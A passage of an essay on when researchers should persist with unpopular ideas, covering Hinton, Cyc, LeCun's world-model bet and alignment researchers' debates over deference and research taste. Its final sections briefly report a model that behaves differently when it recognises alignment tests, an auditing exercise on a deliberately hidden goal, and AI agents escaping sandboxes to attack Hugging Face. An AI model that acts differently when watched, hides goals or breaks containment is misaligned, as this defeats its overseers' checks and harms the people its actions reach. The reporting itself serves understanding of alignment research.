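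Anyone who uses this reply for their own idea should be able to name the missing resource and say whether it is getting cheaper. Supporters of neural networks could have pointed to computing power, which was getting cheaper all along. Hinton told Ng that the machines he could use became about a hundred times faster between 1986 and 1993.

### Cyc

Doug Lenat, a computer scientist known for programs that searched for new mathematical concepts, believed in symbolic AI as persistently as Hinton believed in neural networks. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc in Austin, Texas. He thought AI programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that dead people stay dead or that you can't be in two places at once. His team would write this knowledge by hand in formal logic. Lenat expected the program to understand ordinary text once it had enough of this knowledge,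 and then to learn the rest by reading.

He expected Cyc to take about ten years and worked on it until he died in 2023. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the total at roughly 30 million hand-built statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc found some paying customers, but it never learned mainly by reading on its own. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word, picked up a good deal of common sense without anyone entering it by hand.

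Lenat had most of the qualities that people now praise in Hinton. He held on for decades after his approach went out of fashion, and critics found his reason hard to dismiss because AI programs of the 1980s did lack common sense. But his method couldn't solve that problem at a price anyone would pay. It needed skilled human labour, which, unlike the computing power neural networks needed, doesn't become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. That difference was visible fairly early, and it is one of the few that people could identify without knowing the result.

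Lenat never concluded that he was wrong. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that language models needed the kind of explicit knowledge and reasoning that Cyc had. If Lenat had followed Hinton's rule, to continue until you understand why you are wrong, he would never have stopped.

Cyc is also a famous failure, with a company and a large literature. Most failed bets leave only a few unread papers, so even someone who counts the known failures will underestimate how much researchers lose by persisting.

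### LeCun's bet against language models

The outcome of LeCun's latest bet is not yet known. He left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His central claim, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, is that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. He wants to build world models instead, which predict how the physical world will change in response to an action, so that a machine can compare several plans before it moves.

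LeCun repeated his favourite argument in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-like pieces of text. At about three bytes each, they total somewhat under 100 terabytes, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

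The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Much of what the eye receives each second repeats the second before, so we may learn far less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. People born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason as well as anyone else. The argument is also strongest against models that learn from text alone, but in Seoul in October 2026 LeCun himself described language models as capturing knowledge from text, images and video, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

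LeCun acknowledged to the same audience that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, but said that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports his view that today's AI replays existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. If AI does more than that in two such demanding fields, it is harder to be confident about where its limits lie. But these exceptions don't refute his claims about the physical world, which he bases on the poor performance of robots.

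His own method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next word itself, a JEPA turns two views of the same thing into lists of numbers and learns to predict one list from the other, so it can ignore unpredictable details. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a small text model to give matching numbers to different descriptions of the same scene. To test whether the similarities it found matched those found by an image model, they took about a thousand captioned pictures and counted how many of each one's ten nearest neighbours the two models had in common. Their model, with 109 million parameters, shared about 1.8 of the ten on average with the image model. The best language model they tried, with 72 billion parameters, shared about 1.5.

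That is an impressive result for a model more than 600 times smaller, and it supports LeCun's view that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn how the world is organised. But agreeing with an image model about which scenes are similar does not show that a model can plan or act. Balestriero and LeCun also say that their theory does not cover the JEPAs used as world models, which predict the effects of actions.

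LeCun could be right that language models will fall short of human intelligence and still be wrong that JEPAs will get there, just as Hinton was right about learning and wrong about Boltzmann machines. LeCun is also much less alone than Hinton was. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for eight years when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end. A billion dollars from investors suggests that many people think the bet could succeed, or that the payoff would justify even a small chance of success.

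### What happens to people who stay put

We can't calculate a success rate from individual bets, so it would help to follow a large group of researchers, including those who failed. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) comes closest to this for machine learning. Bao and Li took 5,359 people who had published at either of the field's two main conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. For each author and year, they scored how similar the text of new papers was to the author's earlier work, from 0 to 100. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference that year.

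Their regression compares each author with the same author in other years, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as talent. It also controls for general trends and for the number and standing of co-authors. Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made no detectable difference to impact. From 2013, the first year after AlexNet, each 10-point rise in similarity to earlier work went with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank, so a 30-point rise went with a fall of about five.

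Persistent authors did publish more. Ten extra points of similarity were associated with about a quarter of a paper more per year, both before and after 2013. Some of this may be due to how Bao and Li measured similarity, since five new papers are more likely than one to overlap with an author's past work. Impact rose most for authors whose new papers overlapped with their old ones by 25 to 50 per cent.

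This is weak evidence against Hinton's advice, because most of these authors had been working on the mainstream methods of the 2000s, such as support vector machines, rather than on an unpopular idea. Deep learning then replaced those methods as the mainstream. People who had stuck with neural networks since the 1990s also count as persistent, but there were few of them. The same analysis of the years around 1995, when neural networks were losing favor, might well show a penalty for staying with them. That penalty would have harmed the researchers who stayed, but it would have been a poor guide to which approach would win.

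Citations are a doubtful measure here for the same reason. After 2013 far more people were writing about deep learning, so a deep learning paper had more potential citers, whatever its quality. The study also has a survivorship problem. It can measure an author's persistence only in years when one of the two conferences accepted a paper by that author, and the full analysis of impact covers just 2,739 of the 5,359 authors. People whose old-fashioned papers were no longer good enough, or no longer welcome, drop out of the analysis. Staying put could therefore have been more harmful than the study estimates.

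A much larger study by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, points the other way. They examined millions of papers and patents and found that work has less impact the further its authors move from their earlier work. For papers, they measured this distance by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the author cited earlier. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' previous work were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with about 2 per cent of the papers furthest away. The penalty has grown over the past five decades.

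Researchers may change topic because their work is going badly, which would make changing look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers whom outside events had pushed or pulled into new areas, including those who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, and found a penalty for changing topic among them too.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who dropped support vector machines for neural networks in 2014 probably kept citing many of the same journals and conferences. Hill and colleagues would count that as a short move, while Bao and Li would see a large change in the text. Both studies are compatible with moving a moderate distance within a field when the evidence shifts, and with the warning against starting again in a field you know nothing about.

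Neither study tests Hinton's advice, because neither singles out people whose field had rejected their idea. A better test would take everyone who submitted a neural network paper to the main conference in 2000, add those who submitted papers on other approaches that reviewers disliked that year, and compare the people who carried on with those who switched. These researchers' careers would be more informative than Hinton's because most of them would never have become famous.

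## How alignment researchers argue over the lesson

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and researchers disagree about which approaches could work. Newcomers therefore have to decide early how far to trust their own judgement. Hinton's advice came up by name in at least one argument about this.

### Whether newcomers should defer

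Around 2021 Toby Shevlane, who was finishing a doctorate in AI governance, posted advice for new researchers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. He guessed that 80 to 100 per cent of a beginner's project ideas are bad. He recommended writing down at least ten, asking someone more senior to rank the best few, and changing direction quickly. But he recalled that when colleagues were lukewarm about an early idea of his on safer ways to release AI models, he started the paper anyway, and they became excited when they saw a draft. He thought that by then he had enough experience to back his own ideas a little more.

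One commenter recalled Hinton's argument that you should trust your intuitions because, if they are bad, you won't be a good researcher anyway. The commenter found this logic suspicious and Hinton's experience badly selection-biased, since he may have been lucky to back neural networks early. But the commenter also feared that too many effective altruists lean on expert opinion and too few have strong convictions and excellent taste. Advice to defer could help most researchers but still deprive the field of the few who would succeed as Hinton did.

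Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, apparently wrote the main reply, because its writer links to "my FAQ" and Shah's *FAQ* (2021) gives career advice to alignment researchers. The reply compares three rules: always defer to experts, defer for about three years and then trust your intuitions, or always trust your intuitions. Shah defends the three-year rule. He guesses that over 95 per cent of new AI doctoral students at Berkeley have bad ideas, although the programme is very selective, and that over 80 per cent of graduates would call their first ideas significantly worse than their later ones.

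These figures are Shah's impressions, since nobody ran the survey. His explanation is more persuasive. Beginners often don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from running experiments, and cleverness rarely makes up for that. But he doesn't want them to defer for ever, because he thinks anyone who hopes to add to human knowledge needs an inside view, a detailed model of the problem that they have worked out themselves.

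Shah also has a fairly narrow idea of deference. In an example from his FAQ, Bob asks an expert, Alice, what to work on, thinks hard about her answer, and prefers something else. Shah thinks Bob should follow his own conclusion. When another commenter asked how this fitted the three-year rule, Shah answered that Alice had given Bob about five minutes. He would defer to a supervisor who spends hours on a project and keeps giving feedback, because that involvement is a much better reason to listen than someone's reputation.

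Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that some young researchers have great ideas and should work on them. He guessed that about 20 per cent of the students at a selective summer programme already had generally good ideas. He argued that senior people in AI governance can split their field into smaller problems and hand them out, but that alignment has no such agreed structure. Kulveit thought some of the best work by young alignment researchers came from curiosity and from ignoring authority. One of his examples was a paper on mesa-optimisers, AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training. Shah replied that its junior authors had talked a lot with senior researchers while writing it.

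Another comment, probably also Kulveit's, suggests that Hinton is advising his younger self, so his advice suits people much like the young Hinton. The commenter also warns that three years is long enough to retrain someone's intuitions, and that students may replace the question they cared about with one that has supervisors and a doctoral programme. The commenter's example is physics, where supervisors discouraged students from asking what quantum mechanics means, which may have delayed quantum computing by decades. Shah called this a just-so story, and the commenter offers no evidence for the delay.

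But the comment makes a good point about Shah's imagined survey. By their fourth year, most of those physics students would probably agree that their early questions were foolish. A survey of graduates can't show whether their taste improved or just came to match their department's.

Whether deferring is better depends heavily on these guesses. As a made-up example, suppose five of 100 new students have a good idea, bad ideas produce nothing, and everyone defers for three years. If one in five students drops their original question for good, the field loses one good idea and gains 100 three-year stretches of competent, supervised work. Deferring is then better unless a good idea is worth more than 100 of those stretches. If 20 students have good ideas, as at Kulveit's summer programme, the field loses four and the threshold falls to 25. Neural networks would easily pass either threshold,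 but most good ideas are worth far less.

### Whether the field is working on the wrong problems

Researchers have the same dispute about whole research programmes. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. He imagines a newcomer, Alice, who tries to get an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge answers they couldn't check alone. He has modest results to show, so he stays and funders keep paying him.

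This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60 per cent of the first group leave, compared with 10 per cent of the second. After three years about three people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones, although nobody has decided that the easy ones matter more. Wentworth grants that this model doesn't show that the easy problems matter less. He assumes that most current work misses the real obstacles, and leaves the arguments for that to other essays.

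Wentworth doesn't mention the neural network pioneers, but his complaint resembles Hinton's about fashion. The history only partly supports him. Most researchers did leave neural networks, but the networks kept producing results that outsiders could verify, such as LeCun's cheque reader. Alice has no such results, and persisting when nothing works is different from persisting with a method that works on a small scale. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can find a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a mostly separate community.

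Much of the work Wentworth favours is close to agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, agency and rational choice. Most alignment research is instead prosaic, meaning it assumes developers will build powerful AI with methods much like today's. Wentworth had praised a theory conference, but one of its organisers called his blanket dismissal of mainstream research silly. The organiser considers theory neglected and perhaps crucial, but accepts that in many possible futures it comes too late or never produces useful results, while prosaic methods succeed.

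Another defender of theory replied that prosaic work is valuable but already gets far more attention, so an additional researcher would contribute more by working on foundations. This is the argument from the division of cognitive labour. It can hold even if theory is less likely to succeed than prosaic work, as long as theory has a reasonable chance of producing useful results in time.

Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream, thinks dissenters have to show their ideas working in an experiment or model, partly because it is easy to fool yourself with a beautiful idea. He warned them against settling into the role of an "outsider who makes no real progress".

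Some theorists now have institutional support. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment theory start-up Timaeus have founded Sequent, a non-profit with a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. If Sequent keeps paying researchers whose bets fail, it will bear some of their risk, as Carnegie Mellon did for Hinton.

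Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, still favours theory, though he thinks events have vindicated Paul Christiano's idea of prosaic AGI (Ngo, 2026, *What just happened?*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Christiano thought developers might build it without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

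His account also includes a more recent unpopular idea that did well. In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, gave its safety team a talk arguing that AGI was about six years away, based on the intuition that deep learning would keep improving as it got bigger. Ngo recalls that almost nobody at DeepMind agreed except its co-founder Shane Legg. The company's most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms mattered, and they paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first language models. So the people who were slow to see that language models mattered were also trusting their own taste.

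Ngo is nevertheless excited about agent foundations now, as a way of aligning the neural networks that prosaic methods produce. He thinks Christiano was wrong to treat understanding intelligence as useful mainly for building a different kind of AI. If that's right, the success of prosaic AI is weak evidence about which alignment research to do. But Ngo doesn't recommend that beginners start with grand theory. His earlier *AGI safety career advice* tells junior researchers that they can't plan to think mainly about high-level solutions, because this would steer them away from useful work. This advice is close to Shah's three-year rule.

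### Training taste on feedback

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, makes the best case for the empirical side. In the series of posts that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), he compares research taste to a neural network that starts with poor settings and needs a lot of data. Researchers can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months to learn whether a project was a good idea. Their judgement therefore improves much faster for experiments than for projects.

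A mentor can supply some of the missing data. Nanda suggests predicting what your mentor will say before you ask and, when you're wrong, working out why. A student who needs six months to judge each project gets six lessons in three years, while one who asks a mentor a question every week gets about 150. But a mentor's answers are opinions about what will work, so a student can learn the mentor's mistakes just as quickly. Kulveit's worry about retrained intuitions applies here too.

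Nanda values conviction because it helps people persist through setbacks, but he thinks most researchers become confident well before their intuitions become accurate. This is a problem for Hinton's advice, since a beginner can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how strong they feel.

In 2025, Nanda's own team gave up on a large idea, that of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. The team had worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains that the team had improved how accurately the features reproduced the original activity, but didn't know how much those improvements mattered.

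The team learned more when it tried the tools on specific tasks. It had predicted, for example, that classifiers built from these features would handle unfamiliar data better, which was mostly false. The tools were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but not good enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. Nanda and colleagues now recommend exploring an idea for a limited period, often about two weeks, then looking for a task that tests it. They allow one extension if no such task turns up.

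They accept that this may mean missing some breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep following its curiosity. But they think more researchers persist too long than give up too early, and that persevering is easier than "figuring out which ideas are the great ones". One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

Two days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that research is about big bets with big payoffs, and that a method we understand is more likely to keep working on future AI. He also says his approach gives researchers good feedback. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (parts that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple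 behaviour of a language model. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

This is weaker evidence than Ng's graph, which measured accuracy, what people wanted from the networks. Gao's circuits come from small models that his group trained specially to be easy to understand, and he doesn't yet know how far the method will extend to ordinary ones. One sympathetic reader thought an approach should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

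Both sides want experiments to guide them, so they differ mainly over how long to wait and which results count as progress. Neither Nanda's team nor Gao argues from the story of the neural network pioneers, which would have been little help in choosing between two weeks and ten years.

### Less time

The best-known backpropagation paper came out 26 years before AlexNet, and alignment researchers may not have that long. Nanda and colleagues are unsure when AGI will arrive, but they think two to five years is likely enough that they particularly value work that would be useful by then. If AGI arrives in three years, a student who starts deferring to others now would be ready to trust their own judgement just as time ran out, though spending those years on a bad idea of their own would be no better.

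Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon reduce the value of slow research, but they don't always make it a bad bet. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work, has a 30 per cent chance of getting them, and would then have a 20 per cent chance of working. Its overall chance is 6 per cent, slightly better than the 5 per cent chance that a method ready today is good enough. If the chance of getting ten years falls to 10 per cent, the theory's chance falls to 2 per cent.

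AI could also speed up the theory. Agent foundations is partly mathematics, which AI now does very well, although someone still has to find the right definitions and questions. Researchers may have more time to use that help if Shah is right about automated AI research. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Shah expects the first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so an explosion in AI progress would follow years later rather than months.

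### No public contest

The ImageNet contest won over leading critics of neural networks. Alignment has no test that opposing camps would accept in this way.

Part of the difficulty is that an AI can behave differently when it knows it is being tested, which an image classifier in 2012 could not do. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising the tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken that recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The alteration might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda's team doubts it.

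In one partial test, a group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. The test had a clear right answer, but the searchers also received a dataset containing some suspicious training documents, and some of the successful methods amounted to searching it cleverly. For a real AI with a hidden goal, there might be no such documents to find.

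Alignment researchers who persist with an unpopular idea may never get a result that vindicates them, as the 2012 ImageNet contest did for the deep learning pioneers. A mistaken group could also carry on for longer, since no contest would show that it was wrong. This makes Shai's demand for working demonstrations more important, even if each demonstration settles only a small part of the question.

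### The pioneers disagree about the danger

People sometimes treat the pioneers' record as a reason to trust them about AI risk. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. All three have the same record of persistence, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right about extinction.

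Counting votes helps very little. If you start out undecided and each of the three men has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, then a two-to-one majority is right 60 per cent of the time, as often as any one of them alone. Their judgements are not in fact independent, since they have worked together and influenced each other for decades.

Ngo describes a similar misuse of someone's record. Because Christiano's predictions about AI progress were coming true, people took his joining OpenAI as evidence for the company's research directions and overall strategy. His accuracy about the pace of progress did not show that OpenAI was right about what to build, and Ngo criticises him for not correcting people in public.

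LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. He told Fortune that the agents did what people had asked, and that companies had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, such incidents should become rare at companies that build better sandboxes. Even then, a sandbox might not hold an AI much more capable than the people who designed it, which is the case that worries Hinton and Bengio.
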